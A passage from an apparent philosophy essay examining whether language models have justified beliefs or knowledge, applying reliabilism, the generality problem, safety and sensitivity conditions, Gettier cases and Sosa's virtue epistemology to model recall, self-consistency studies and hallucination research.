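If the trouble with a broad type is that it mixes easy questions with hard ones, we could keep dividing it until no mixture is left. James Beebe proposed roughly this in 2004. He first requires that all members of a type solve the same information-processing problem, with the same algorithm, on the same kind of cognitive system. He then divides the type by every factor that is statistically relevant to truth. A factor F is relevant to a type T if

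P(true | T and F) ≠ P(true | T)

The right type is the broadest one that contains the belief and can't be divided further by a factor that affects the model's accuracy. How often people mention a person is such a factor, because accuracy falls from 85 to 40 per cent for people who are rarely mentioned. The day of the week is not, because accuracy doesn't vary by day.

The division goes further, though. If the model correctly answers four of ten questions about obscure people, including the one about Brandt, those four answers form a type with a success rate of 100 per cent, which no further division can change. The six wrong answers form a type with a rate of zero. Beebe's rule therefore makes the belief about Brandt perfectly justified, but only because the belief is true. Julien Dutant and Olsson published this objection in 2013, showing that on Beebe's rule every true belief comes from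 a perfectly reliable type and every false belief from a perfectly unreliable one.

Dutant and Olsson also considered several repairs. One was to ban types that refer to the outcome, such as "correct answers". But other descriptions can pick out the same cases without mentioning truth. For example, nearly every answer of the type "answering 'Odense' about someone whose baptism the Odense registers record" will be true. They concluded that reliabilists should abandon statistical solutions.

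Kampa, in *A New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem*, thinks they went too far. He keeps Beebe's rule but admits a narrower type only if its members solve a narrower problem, use a narrower procedure or run on a narrower kind of system. The model's right and wrong answers about obscure people don't differ in any of these ways, so they stay in one type, and all ten beliefs get a reliability of 40 per cent.

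This blocks the collapse, but it seems unable to account for outside conditions such as good light, which affect accuracy without changing the procedure. Kampa answers that the inputs a system receives help define the problem it solves. Seeing in good light is then a different problem from seeing in general, and answering questions about rarely mentioned people may likewise be a separate problem. If so, the process type is 40 per cent accurate, and the belief about Brandt is unjustified.

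But the four questions the model answers correctly are also a set of inputs. If any set of inputs can define a problem, those four define one that the model solves perfectly, and Dutant and Olsson's objection applies again. Kampa therefore needs to limit which sets of inputs count, and the limit can't depend on which questions the model gets right.

### Algorithms, parameters and circuits

Lyons looks for that kind of limit in psychology. He proposes that two tokens belong to the same type if and only if they use the same complete algorithm with the same parameter values. An algorithm is a step-by-step way of getting from inputs to outputs. Looking up the answer in a table, adding one number repeatedly, and using the method learned at school are three algorithms for multiplication. A parameter is a psychological variable that affects processing in a lawlike way, such as attention, mood or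 the strength of a feeling of knowing. Truth isn't a parameter, because it has no effect on how the believer processes anything, so the types can't collapse in the way Beebe's do.

Applying this proposal to a language model takes more than the code its engineers have. The code specifies the same kinds of arithmetic whether the model is naming Brandt's birthplace or writing a sonnet. If that arithmetic is the algorithm, the model has only one, and (parameters aside) everything it believes gets the same 90 per cent, which is the no-distinction problem again. The same code would also run a network with random weights, whose answers would be gibberish, so the code alone can't explain why the trained model is reliable. The procedures that do explain it are in the weights, which the engineers didn't write.

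Lyons has a test for separating procedures within one system. If any damage that removed a person's ability to recognise dogs would also remove the ability to recognise cats, the two abilities share an algorithm. Researchers can apply something like this test to a network by switching off parts of it. If switching off one part (a circuit) ruins the model's arithmetic but leaves its biographical answers intact, then arithmetic and biography are separate types of process. Such a result is plausible for at least some tasks. The small network studied by Nanda and colleagues, for instance, used two procedures for the same sums at different stages of training.

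A model probably uses mostly the same circuits to recall facts about famous and obscure people. If so, only a parameter could distinguish the two cases. How often people mention Brandt is a fact about the training text, but it could affect a variable inside the model, such as how strongly the weights link his name to a town. If the link is weak, the relevant type is something like "recalling a biographical fact from a weak link", and its accuracy may be near 40 per cent. If hundreds of websites have copied one good encyclopedia entry about Brandt, the link may be strong and the type reliable, even though few authors have written about him. This verdict is more sensible than those the other proposals give, provided that models have such a variable and that it affects their processing systematically.

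The test could also divide types too finely. Suppose engineers could delete the link between Brandt and Odense while leaving every other answer unchanged. Recalling this one fact would then seem to have its own mechanism, and so its own type, which brings back the single-case problem. Lyons could reply that a stored fact is data for a mechanism rather than part of it. That distinction is easy to draw in a computer with separate memory and processor, but much harder in a neural network, where the same weights both store facts and process them.

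Lyons also accepts a surprising verdict about a birdwatcher who uses one good method for all birds but, without knowing it, always gets a certain species wrong. As long as no parameter differs, Lyons holds that her beliefs about that species are as justified as her other beliefs about birds. Likewise, if a model recalls the goldfish myth as strongly as it recalls ordinary facts about animals, its belief about goldfish would be false but justified. That seems right if justification depends only on how the model processes what it has learned, but wrong if the quality of its sources also matters.

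### Which cases count

After choosing a process type, a reliabilist must also choose the cases over which to measure its reliability, called the range of evaluation. Conee and Feldman borrow a standard from William Alston, who counts a process as reliable if it would yield mostly truths in the situations "we typically encounter". They add in a note that it is unclear who "we" are. For a language model, it is also unclear what is typical, because a user can type anything. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token inputs, nearly all of them gibberish.

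Stefan Buijsman uses AI systems to argue that reliabilists should measure a process's reliability over a smaller range of inputs. He considers people who believe whatever label an image classifier gives. Nearly every classifier is unreliable over all possible images, most of which look like static, and many are unreliable even over realistic ones. In 2019 Michael Alcorn and colleagues turned pictures of vehicles to unusual angles, and a classifier that had done perfectly on the usual views got 97 per cent of the possible poses wrong. It labelled an overturned school bus a snowplough. Buijsman still thinks people can get justified beliefs from such systems in ordinary use. He thinks narrower process types can't explain this, because types drawn from human psychology are too broad, and with statistical types, reliability reduces to whether the belief is true.

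A sceptic about machine knowledge can accept all this for the person using the system and still deny that the system itself has justified beliefs. But human vision would also fail on most of the patterns of light that could reach an eye, and hardly anyone thinks this makes ordinary visual beliefs unjustified. If it is fair to judge people's vision over a small range of inputs, a model's failures on gibberish shouldn't count against what it believes about Latvia.

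Buijsman's own rule limits the range to cases where the system reaches, or should have reached, a belief with similar content from an input that is a plausible variation on the actual one. He also requires that the system's reliability over this range be no accident, for example because its developers trained it on such cases. In one study, a program that classified faces by gender was about 99 per cent accurate for white men but only 65 per cent accurate for the group on which it did worst. Under Buijsman's rule, the program can be a source of justified beliefs about white men even if it isn't for the other group.

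The restriction on content would matter for Brandt. Suppose the model names Odense as the birthplace of 20 obscure Danish craftsmen and is right about 6 of them, and that it misses 4 others who were born there. It is then right in 6 of these 24 cases, or 25 per cent. Perhaps it has learned that Odense is a reasonable guess for a Dane. Its 40 per cent accuracy on all questions about obscure people would hide this.

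Whether a process counts as reliable depends on which other cases are similar enough to include. Lyons imagines someone who "multiplies" by adding. This works for 2 × 2, and if that were the only case included, the belief that 2 × 2 = 4 would be justified. Buijsman replies that the range of cases must be reasonably large and must not be chosen by looking at where the process succeeds. He leaves open exactly how large it should be, and he leaves the account of non-accidental reliability to later work.

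Similarity is especially hard to measure for text. "Johan Brandt" and "Johann Brandt" differ by one letter but could refer to two different men. "The Odense clockmaker who died in 1791" shares no words with either name but might refer to one of those men. Researchers could instead compare the model's internal activations, but then two questions might count as similar only because the model confuses them.

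Choosing the range of questions may raise the generality problem again. Measuring "answering history questions" only over questions about obscure people gives the same figure, 40 per cent, as measuring "answering questions about obscure people" over all its cases. Buijsman recognises that one can describe the cases either way. His proposal is still an advance if similarity of content and input is a more principled guide than earlier rules for choosing process types, but showing this requires an account of similarity, which the proposal lacks.

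Peter Graham instead limits the test of reliability to the normal circumstances in which a process acquired its function. Young birds that recognise a parent by the red spot on its beak are reliable in the nest, even if a cardboard cut-out in a laboratory would fool them. For a model, the nearest equivalent is its training. But Buijsman points out that training data can leave out normal cases, such as a stop sign with tape on it. The designers' intentions are no better a guide, because the builders of GPT-3, an early language model, probably didn't expect it to manage so many tasks.

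The user's wording raises a similar question. In *Reliabilism Applied*, a blog post about relying on AI to debug code, sotto voce notes that the same model does better with a detailed request than with a vague one. The post leaves open whether the user is part of the process or only a condition it works under, as fog is for vision. If we are asking what the model itself knows, it seems more natural to treat the wording as a condition, just as a barrister may confuse a witness with a leading question without becoming part of the witness's memory.

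### When the questions or the world change

A model's reliability depends on the range of questions it is asked, so it can change under what machine-learning engineers call distribution shift, when the cases a system handles in use differ from those in its training. Sometimes only the mixture changes. Suppose a model correctly answers 40 per cent of history questions about obscure people and 90 per cent of other history questions. If it serves schoolchildren, and one question in ten is about an obscure person, its accuracy is 85 per cent. If it serves genealogists, and the proportion is one in two, its accuracy falls to 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 40 = 65 per cent, although its weights and its ability on each kind of question are the same.

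Suppose a reliabilist sets the threshold for justification at 80 per cent reliability and measures "answering history questions" over actual use. They would have to say that the model's belief about the date of the Battle of Hastings is justified when a pupil asks and unjustified when a genealogist does. That is hard to accept, which is a good reason to prefer either narrower process types or a range of questions that doesn't depend on who is asking.

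The facts can also change after training. Kazakhstan renamed its capital Nur-Sultan in 2019 and restored the old name, Astana, in 2022. A model whose training text ended in 2021 would go on answering "Nur-Sultan". Brandt's birthplace can't change, but the holders of public offices can. If 15 per cent of offices change hands each year, a model that had every holder right at the end of its training would have 85 per cent right after one year and about 72 per cent after two (0.85²).

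The process becomes less reliable over time if we measure it against the present, even though nothing inside the model changes. It stays reliable indefinitely if we measure it against the training period, even when someone consults the model fifty years later. Goldman's original theory concerns how a belief came about, so it would tend to support using the training period. His condition about ignored evidence helps with the worst results, because a model that can see today's date has a reason to doubt its old list of ministers.

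The new evil demon problem is an extreme version of the same difficulty. Stewart Cohen raised it in 1984, and Sosa, in *Reliabilism and intellectual virtue*, lists it and the generality problem among the three main problems for reliabilism. If a demon deceived Anna by giving her experiences exactly like yours, and she had exactly your beliefs, her perception and reasoning would lead her almost entirely to false beliefs. Process reliabilism seems to imply that her beliefs would be unjustified, but many people think she would be as justified as you are, since she would respond to the same experiences in the same way.

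*Epistemic justification in (Hu)man and Machine* compares Anna, whom a demon deceives, with a machine-learning model under distribution shift. Her ways of forming beliefs work in our world but fail, as expected, in the demon's world, because they aren't suited to its conditions. The essay concludes that reliabilism escapes the demon objection if it measures a process's reliability relative to a domain.

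The comparison explains why Anna gets things wrong, but it doesn't answer the objection that she seems justified despite her errors. To agree that she is justified, a reliabilist has to measure the reliability of her processes in our world, or in normal conditions, rather than in the world where she uses them. The essay discusses normal conditions as one option but says that nobody has yet defined them precisely.

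A language model could have a counterpart like Anna. In another world, authors deceived by a demon might write the same text as ours, although Latvia, Odense and Brandt don't exist there. Training on that text could produce a model with the same weights. Many people will feel less sure that this model is justified than that Anna is. If so, they may judge Anna justified because she has experiences and does her best with them, which suggests that their idea of justification isn't purely reliabilist. Someone who finds the two cases alike can judge the reliability of both by how they would do in our world, and count both as justified.

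The model that still answers "Nur-Sultan" is a mild case of the same kind. Its internal state did not change when the capital changed its name. If it was justified before, it would be odd for it to lose that justification overnight, with no sign that anything had changed.

### Whether models make the problem worse

According to the blog post, the generality problem "intensifies" for AI because one model's reliability varies so much with the task and the prompt. People's reliability varies too, and a historian of Danish clockmaking may be unreliable about Danish politics. But ordinary speech has rough categories for what people do, such as remembering or guessing, and people share a fairly stable environment in which their reliability can be measured. Neither is true of models. Developers also replace models often, so a record of one model's reliability may not apply to the next.

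In another respect, models are easier to study than people. A researcher can put the same question about Brandt to the same weights a thousand times, with no memory carried over between attempts, and then change one word or switch off one part of the network. Nobody can do that with a person, who would remember the first attempt. Researchers can therefore measure the reliability of almost any process type they can describe, but those measurements don't settle which type counts, which is the question the generality problem raises.

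The generality problem also affects theories on which knowledge depends on whether a belief could easily have been false, so it gives reliabilists no special reason to avoid models. Baker-Hytch (2018), in *Complexly Based Beliefs and the Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, points out that these theories hold the believer's method fixed, so they need a rule for how broadly to describe it. He argues that beliefs based on many pieces of evidence are especially hard to handle. In his example, a historian infers from chronicles, coins and a pamphlet that a king called Alberich freed the slaves of his kingdom. "Inferring from exactly these sources" may describe only one inference ever made, while "inferring from historical sources" covers both careful and careless work. Baker-Hytch thinks that no description of the method gives the right verdict in such cases. If he is right, the problem will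 matter more as models more often combine many documents to reach one conclusion.

Olsson notes that reliabilists don't have to find a single type of process if all the types that could reasonably count are reliable, or all of them are unreliable. When a good model names Riga as the capital of Latvia, it is answering a question, answering a geography question, and recalling a fact that appears in thousands of texts. All of these are probably reliable, so the choice doesn't affect whether the model's belief is justified. The choice does matter for its belief about where Brandt was born, and a reliabilist who has no principled way to choose should leave open whether the model knows this.

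## Lucky truths: safety, sensitivity and Gettier cases

A reliable process can still produce a true belief by luck. Zhao (2021), in *A Dilemma for Globalized Safety*, describes someone who sees a clock reading twelve and believes it is twelve o'clock. She is right, and reading clocks is normally a reliable way to tell the time, but this clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Like Smith with his ten coins, she has a good reason for a true belief and still doesn't know. A language model could be in the same position if its recall were generally reliable but it got a particular fact right by accident.

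### Sensitivity and safety

Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 that knowledge must be sensitive, meaning that if the belief were false, the believer would not hold it by the same method. The woman's belief about the time fails this test, because at five past twelve the clock would still have shown twelve. Nozick included the method to handle cases such as a grandmother who sees that her grandson is well. If he were ill, the family would keep him away and tell her he was fine, so she would still believe he was well. But she would then be relying on the family's word instead of her eyes, so she can still know he is well when she sees him.

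A belief is safe if, formed in the same way, it could not easily have been false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* names Timothy Williamson, Duncan Pritchard and Ernest Sosa as the foremost defenders of this condition. To test for safety, we ask whether the belief is true in nearby possibilities, which are situations only slightly different from the actual one. Zhao's definition requires the belief to be true in all of them. A version by Pritchard, quoted in *Beware of Safety*, requires it to be true in most of them and in all of the very closest. The woman's belief is unsafe because she could easily have looked at the clock a minute earlier and been wrong about the time.

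A belief can meet one condition and fail the other, because sensitivity concerns the nearest situation in which the belief is false, however remote, while safety concerns only situations close to ours. In a famous example, Henry drives through a district full of barn fronts that look like barns from the road. He happens to look at the only real barn and believes that there is a barn in the field. Many philosophers judge that he doesn't know this, since he could easily have looked at a fake. His belief may still be sensitive, because without the barn the field might have been empty, and then he wouldn't have believed there was a barn in it.

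A model could face the same problem. Suppose pranksters have filled the web with biographies of a hundred invented Danish clockmakers, alongside one genuine biography, of Johan Brandt. A model that learned all of them equally well is right about Brandt, and its answer comes from a good source. But a user could easily have asked about one of the invented clockmakers, and the model would have given a false answer just as readily. Whether those false answers count against its knowing about Brandt depends on how broadly we describe its method, so the generality problem applies here too.

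### Facts that change after training

Suppose a model correctly names Latvia's current finance minister, who also held the office when training ended. If this belief were false, it would probably be because the minister had resigned last month. The model's weights would be the same, so it would still give the same name. Its belief is therefore insensitive, and on Nozick's condition it doesn't know who the minister is.

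Beliefs about the past are more likely to be sensitive. If the Battle of Hastings had taken place in 1067, the chroniclers would have written 1067, historians would have repeated it, and the model would have learned that date. But a belief about the past can still be insensitive. If a model answers that Brandt came from Odense only because Odense is a fair guess for a Dane, it would have given the same answer if he had come from somewhere else.

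Human memory can be insensitive in the same way. A man who parked outside his office this morning believes at noon that his car is still there. He would believe this even if someone had stolen it at eleven, yet most of us would say he knows where his car is. If he does, sensitivity is too strict a condition for knowing remembered facts that can change, and it would be unfair to apply it only to models.

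The man will at least find out when he goes home, whereas a fixed model that can't search never will. Safety is a matter of degree, and the model's belief becomes less safe as time passes after training. If 15 per cent of ministers leave office in a year, about 0.3 per cent leave in a week. The model's belief about who is minister could therefore hardly have been false a week after training, but after a year it could easily have been, as could the belief of a sailor who had had no news for a year.

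### Repeated samples as nearby possibilities

Researchers can produce something like nearby possibilities for a model by running it again on the same question. The program draws tokens at random, so the same weights could easily have given another answer. Philosophers can only imagine the nearby possibilities for a person.

Suppose a town's bridge opened in 1871 and we ask two models for the date. Model A gives the right answer in 98 of 100 samples and model B in 60. If a user asks each model once and both give 1871, it is natural to think that A knows the date and B got lucky.

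If safety requires truth in every nearby case, both models fail, because A's two wrong samples are as close to the actual case as its other samples. If it requires truth in most nearby cases, both pass. To separate the models, we need a threshold between "most" and "every". Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model is never wrong, because a model with an error rate of 3 per cent would still get 100 out of 100 about one time in twenty.

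B may have no belief about the bridge at all, just as we wouldn't say that a person believes the answer is 1871 if she gives that year on only six days out of ten. Under greedy decoding, B would output 1871 every time, so resampling tests the network together with the step that draws tokens.

That step may not matter much for recall. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compares four models' answers to 1,094 questions with the usual randomness and with none. The share of complete answers changed by at most 0.46 percentage points. This is weaker evidence of stability than it looks, because changes to individual answers can cancel out in the overall share.

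Researchers who compare samples also have to recognise that "Riga" and "It's Riga" are the same answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. In the simplest version, they then calculate

SE = −Σ P(c) log P(c)

where P(c) is the share of samples with meaning c. This semantic entropy is zero when all the samples mean the same thing. For model A it is about 0.10 if both wrong samples name the same year. For model B it is about 0.67 if all 40 wrong samples name the same year, and about 2.15 if they name 40 different ones. B is wrong equally often either way, so semantic entropy doesn't measure safety directly.

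High entropy is still a useful warning sign that an answer is wrong. Averaged over 30 combinations of model and task, a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one about 79 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to catch answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, as when one model sometimes named the right target of the cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes a very similar wrong one. They say the method doesn't help when a model is systematically wrong.

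### Consistent errors

The stopped clock would pass any test of this kind, since it always gives the same reading, and that reading is right twice a day.

In an early study, *Measuring LLM Self-consistency*, published in *Sociologica*, Jacomy and Borra (2024) tried to use consistency to rule out luck. They asked several models for the birth dates of 128 people, using 32 slightly different wordings and as little randomness as possible. The July 2023 version of GPT-4 was right 54.4 per cent of the time overall and 90.8 per cent when all 32 answers agreed. Jacomy and Borra argued that perfect consistency is enough to exclude luck, and therefore that GPT-4 knew that Steve Jobs was born on 24 February 1955.

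In a counterexample from the same study, Falcon-7B, a much weaker model, was perfectly consistent about 20 people but right about only one. By Jacomy and Borra's standard it knew that one birth date, but its correct answer looks more like the stopped clock's. Consistency is good evidence of knowledge only if the model's consistent answers are usually right, and we can't find that out by repeating a single question.

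Later studies found many consistent errors in better models. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) counted an error as self-consistent if 15 further samples all meant the same as the model's wrong answer. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. On science questions, semantic entropy ranked Llama 3.1 8B's inconsistent errors above its right answers 88 per cent of the time, but its self-consistent errors only 46 per cent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. In *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), all the samples had the same meaning for 39 to 99 per cent of hallucinated answers, depending on the set of questions.

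In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 samples, mostly from models in OpenAI's 2025 GPT-4.1 family, on hard questions in science and mathematics. Agreement correlated only weakly with correctness, with coefficients between 0.20 and 0.59. On the science questions, when at least 80 per cent of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48 per cent of the time. The figure would surely be much lower for questions about European capitals.

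Reasoning before answering makes errors rarer but more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two sizes of the model Qwen3 with reasoning on and off, using the same weights. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. On one mathematics test, the larger model's wrong answers matched 49 per cent of the time with reasoning and 30 per cent without it. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, found that five models with published weights tended to give one wrong answer to each question more often than any other, and that this accounted for nearly all the agreement among their wrong samples. Drawing more samples from such a model mostly repeats the same mistake.

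### Other things that could easily have been different

The training text could also have been slightly different, but to test that properly, developers would have to retrain the model on a slightly different collection, which is very expensive. Comparing the model with another company's is a crude substitute. Tan and colleagues looked at questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors, and Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 per cent of them. But Zhang and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 models in which two models that were both wrong agreed 60 per cent of the time.

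Users could also easily have worded their questions differently. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on paraphrases, with no randomness in the sampling. On a test of obscure facts, GPT-4.1 scored 38.3 per cent with the original wording and 38.4 per cent when they took its most common result across the wordings. Yet the result changed with the wording for about 30 per cent of the questions, for example from right to wrong, or from wrong to no answer. The order of the options in a multiple-choice question also affects accuracy. Althoubi reports that when Ding shuffled them, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50 to 29 per cent. These changes test safety better than a new random draw does, because they affect what the network computes and happen all the time in ordinary use.

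Some changes to a prompt are too large to show whether the original answer was lucky. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, took 995 questions that a model had answered correctly in all 30 samples and added misleading context, such as other AI agents agreeing on a wrong answer. Accuracy fell to 33.8 per cent. This doesn't show that the original answers were lucky, because the model now had testimony as well as its own recall and so, like the grandmother listening to her family, was no longer using the same method. If a person gives up a true belief because six colleagues contradict her, we wouldn't usually infer that she never knew it.

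### Whether every true answer is a Gettier case

The philosophers Hunter Kallay and Kristina Gehrman, writing in VentureBeat, call true AI content "one big Gettier case". They borrow an example from the eighth-century Indian Buddhist philosopher Dharmottara, in which thirsty travellers mistake a mirage for water but find real water under a rock when they reach the spot. Kallay and Gehrman argue that a model's true statement is like the mirage. Good evidence for the statement probably exists somewhere in the training text, as the water existed under the rock, but it played no part in producing the statement. They worry mainly about people who rely on models, but the argument would count equally against the model's own knowledge.

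They also say that models have no justification for what they write. If so, the model's true answers would be lucky guesses rather than Gettier cases, because the believer in a Gettier case is justified. Either way, the argument depends on the causal claim that the evidence does not help produce the answers.

That claim is false of many answers if what informed people have written counts as evidence. Jacomy and Borra found a correlation of 0.72 between how often people viewed someone's Wikipedia page and how consistently the models gave that person's birth date, as we would expect if texts about a person shape the answer. Researchers can also implant invented facts in a model by training, and *Believe It or Not* (2025) tests how deeply models believe them, partly by asking about their causal implications.

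In Dharmottara's example, the hidden water did nothing to cause the mirage, but the fact that the Battle of Hastings took place in 1066 did help to cause the model's answer, through chroniclers, historians and websites. Success rates also matter. If travellers found water under nine out of ten mirages, we would suspect a connection between the two.

Kallay and Gehrman could reply that the model has absorbed only the historians' conclusion and not their evidence, but the same is true of the schoolchild who learned about Neil Armstrong from a book.

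The causal claim is plausible for some answers, though. Suppose the training text includes the parish register recording Brandt's birth in Odense, but the model has retained nothing from it and says "Odense" because Brandt was Danish. The answer is true, but it doesn't depend on the register. To distinguish this case from real recall, researchers could train a small model with and without the register and see whether the answer changes.

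A model's explanations are a poor guide to whether such a connection exists. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) treats a model's correct action as lucky when its explanation is wrong, but whether an action is lucky depends on what produced it. A cyclist who gives a false account of how she keeps her balance isn't staying upright by luck. Evidence in the prompt can affect a model's answer. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) reports that models were accurate and confident when they received true, relevant evidence, and less so when the evidence was irrelevant. The models used evidence imperfectly, since they responded inconsistently when it conflicted.

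### Truths that could not have been false

Mathematics causes a different problem, because a mathematical truth is true in every possible situation. Zhao discusses Pritchard's example of Mathema, who works out 12 × 13 on a calculator and gets 156. He doesn't realise that the calculator is broken and produces numbers at random. His belief could not have been false, so it is trivially both safe and sensitive, even though he was obviously lucky to get the right answer.

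On the simple definition of safety, any correct sum from a language model is safe. Suppose a model is asked to add 48,317 and 25,694, and it gives the right total, 74,011, in 60 of 100 samples and various wrong totals in the rest. Each of the 60 right answers would count as safe.

The usual remedy is to count other beliefs that the believer might have formed in the same way, such as the belief that 12 × 13 is 157. The comparison of models A and B relied on this, since the bridge's opening date can't change now. Pritchard counts every belief formed on the same basis, while Williamson counts beliefs in similar propositions on similar bases. In *Global Safety*, Hirvelä counts only answers to the same question that come from the same competent method. Mathema's belief is then unsafe, and so is the model's answer to the sum it gets right only 60 times in 100.

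It is hard to say how many other beliefs to include. In an example from Sven Bernecker that Zhao discusses, Mia asks a football fan in a bar about a match, and he correctly tells her it was a draw. He could easily have told her the score instead, and the fans in that bar often get scores wrong. Mia still seems to know it was a draw. Similarly, when Jacomy and Borra asked ChatGPT about Jon Micah Sumrall in 2024, it identified him as the singer of the band Kutless but gave birth dates ranging from 1977 to 1980. Its mistakes about the date shouldn't stop it from knowing that he sings in Kutless. Zhao argues that none of the existing rules for choosing which beliefs to include works in every case.

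For arithmetic, we should at least include other sums. A model that had memorised 74,011 from a website might give that answer in every sample and for every wording of the question, then fail when one digit changed. *Beware of Safety* argues that we want to be safe from error, meaning able to get the right answer whatever it turns out to be, and that a belief's being safely true is of no epistemic interest in itself. Changing the digits tests this ability directly.

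Rewording a problem is a milder test, but it can still change whether a model answers correctly. In the study by Faghih and colleagues, GPT-4.1 solved 94 per cent of a set of school word problems as originally written, but for 15 per cent of the problems it answered some wordings correctly and others incorrectly. The simple definition of safety would count all those correct answers as safe.

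## Virtue reliabilism: truth reached through competence

Mathema got the right product from his broken calculator, but not through any ability to multiply. Virtue reliabilists think this is why he doesn't know that 12 × 13 is 156. They hold that people know something when they reach the truth through a competence, a stable disposition to get things right under suitable conditions. Process reliabilists ask how often a way of forming beliefs yields truths, and virtue reliabilists also ask whether the believer's ability explains why a particular belief is true.

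Ernest Sosa first suggested the idea in 1980, at the end of a paper on the structure of justification. *Sosa's Epistemology in Perspective* recounts his proposal that justification belongs first to stable dispositions that lead people to the truth, such as memory, and that particular beliefs inherit it from those dispositions. The virtue definition in the survey by Fierro and colleagues concerns the believer's motives instead.

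### The archer

Sosa compares a belief to an archer's shot. The shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it comes from the archer's skill, and apt if it hits the target because of that skill. A beginner's lucky bullseye is accurate but not adroit, while an expert's skillful shot is still adroit if a gust blows it off target.

A shot can also be accurate and adroit without being apt. In *Virtue Theoretic Epistemology*, Kelp imagines a gust blowing a basketball player's well-aimed free throw off course. A hidden helper with a wind machine then blows the ball back, and it goes in. The player shot skillfully, but the ball went in because of the helper.

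In the same way, a belief is accurate if it is true, adroit if it comes from a competence, and apt if it is true because of that competence. Sosa calls apt belief "animal knowledge" and reserves "reflective knowledge" for apt belief that the believer has also competently assessed. Gettier's Smith inferred that the man who would get the job had ten coins in his pocket. He reasoned well and his belief was true, but it wasn't apt. Lackey (2008), in *Knowledge and credit*, reports that Sosa explains such cases by distinguishing why someone has a belief from why the belief is correct. Smith's reasoning about Jones explains why he has the belief, but not why it is correct.

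Virtue reliabilism depends heavily on what it means to believe the truth "because of" a competence. For Sosa, a competent success is one that manifests the competence, as a glass that shatters on a stone floor manifests its fragility. If someone shoots the glass just before it lands, the glass is fragile and it shatters, but the shattering doesn't manifest its fragility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some critics find it uninformative to say that knowers believe the truth "because of" their virtues, since we don't adequately understand what that means. With a language model, researchers can at least test part of the explanation by switching off the circuits that seem to store a fact and checking whether the answer changes. This would show why the model gave the answer, but to explain why the answer was correct, they would also need to know how the fact came to be stored.

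A shot can be apt even if the archer could easily have missed. Suppose a rival planned to drug her before the competition and failed only because he missed his train. Her bullseye is still due to her skill. Sosa concludes that a belief can be knowledge even if it could easily have been false. He therefore credits Henry, who happens to look at the only real barn in the district, with animal knowledge. According to Brogaard's *Virtue Epistemology and Epistemic Responsibility*, Sosa now requires safety only for the highest of his four grades of knowledge. Duncan Pritchard thinks Henry obviously doesn't know that he is looking at a barn. Most people outside philosophy disagree with Pritchard, according to several experiments cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

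A model that has learned one genuine biography of a Danish clockmaker and a hundred fakes would probably count as knowing about the real man, if learning from biographies is reliable in normal conditions. Sosa's account is stricter about the model that gives the right date for a bridge in 60 samples out of 100. He requires a competence to make success at least highly likely in normal conditions, and 60 per cent isn't highly likely. His account still needs a threshold, as safety did, but it applies to the model's ability rather than to a single belief.

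### Seat, shape and situation

An expert archer keeps her skill while she sleeps, but she can't hit a target. Sosa therefore divides a complete competence into three parts. The seat is the underlying skill, innate or trained. The shape is the person's condition, such as being awake and sober. The situation is the person's surroundings, which for an archer should include enough light and not too much wind.

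The fullest application of this scheme to language models is Ólafsson's (2025) University of Glasgow doctoral thesis, *Trust, Testimony, and Transmission*. Ólafsson argues that a model has the seat of a competence if it would perform reliably enough when in good shape and well situated. A model is in good shape if it is correctly configured, which includes being able to separate fact from fiction in what it has learned. He compares a model that can't do this to a novelist who, when drunk, reports events from her own book as true. A model is well situated if its data are good. He concludes that language models can have complete competence, as long as being in good shape doesn't require consciousness.

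It seems wrong to count the training data as part of the situation. An archer who learned to shoot with a warped bow and now misses with a straight one has a flaw in her skill, even in perfect conditions. Likewise, a model that learned from bad text has a flaw in its weights. Documents that a user pastes into the prompt are part of the situation, because the model receives them only when it answers.

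| Part | In the archer | In a language model | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat | Trained skill | The weights, or the circuits in them that recall a fact or add numbers | The model never learned the fact, or learned a myth |
| Shape | Awake and sober | The settings for drawing tokens, and the character the model is playing | Too much randomness turns the answer into gibberish |
| Situation | Light and wind | The wording of the question, the documents in the prompt, and the state of the world | The capital has changed its name since training |

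It can be hard to tell poor shape from a poor situation. After the long conversation about chakras, a push towards "true" made one model's answers less factual. The transcript is an input, which suggests a poor situation, but it may also have changed the character the model was playing, which suggests poor shape. Whether an answer is apt doesn't depend on which it is, because a complete competence needs skill, shape and situation. The model keeps its underlying skill either way, as the archer does when she is drunk or the light is bad.

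### Recalling and guessing

Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Latvia in plain words, at ordinary settings, and the model answers "Riga". Training on thousands of texts, most of them by people who knew the capital, formed the link between Latvia and Riga in the model's weights. That link produced the answer and explains why it is right. If the model has a belief here, that belief is a good candidate for being apt.

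Now suppose the user asks where the clockmaker Johan Brandt was born. The model has learned only that he was Danish, and it answers "Odense", which happens to be correct. If it says the same about other obscure Danes, it will usually be wrong, so the answer is accurate but not adroit. The answer may be as fluent as the one about Riga, but its fluency manifests a competence for writing English, which doesn't explain why the answer is true.

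A guess can still be apt. Sosa describes a patient at an eye test who starts guessing as the letters get smaller but still reliably gets them right, because his eyes are picking up the shapes. His guesses are apt. Albert's answer that Queen Elizabeth I died in 1603 was probably apt too, if his memory for English history was good enough. Ólafsson thinks a model's predictions are like the patient's guesses. At their best, he says, they amount to "sub-credal" animal knowledge, which is apt affirmation without full belief. He denies that current models have reflective knowledge.

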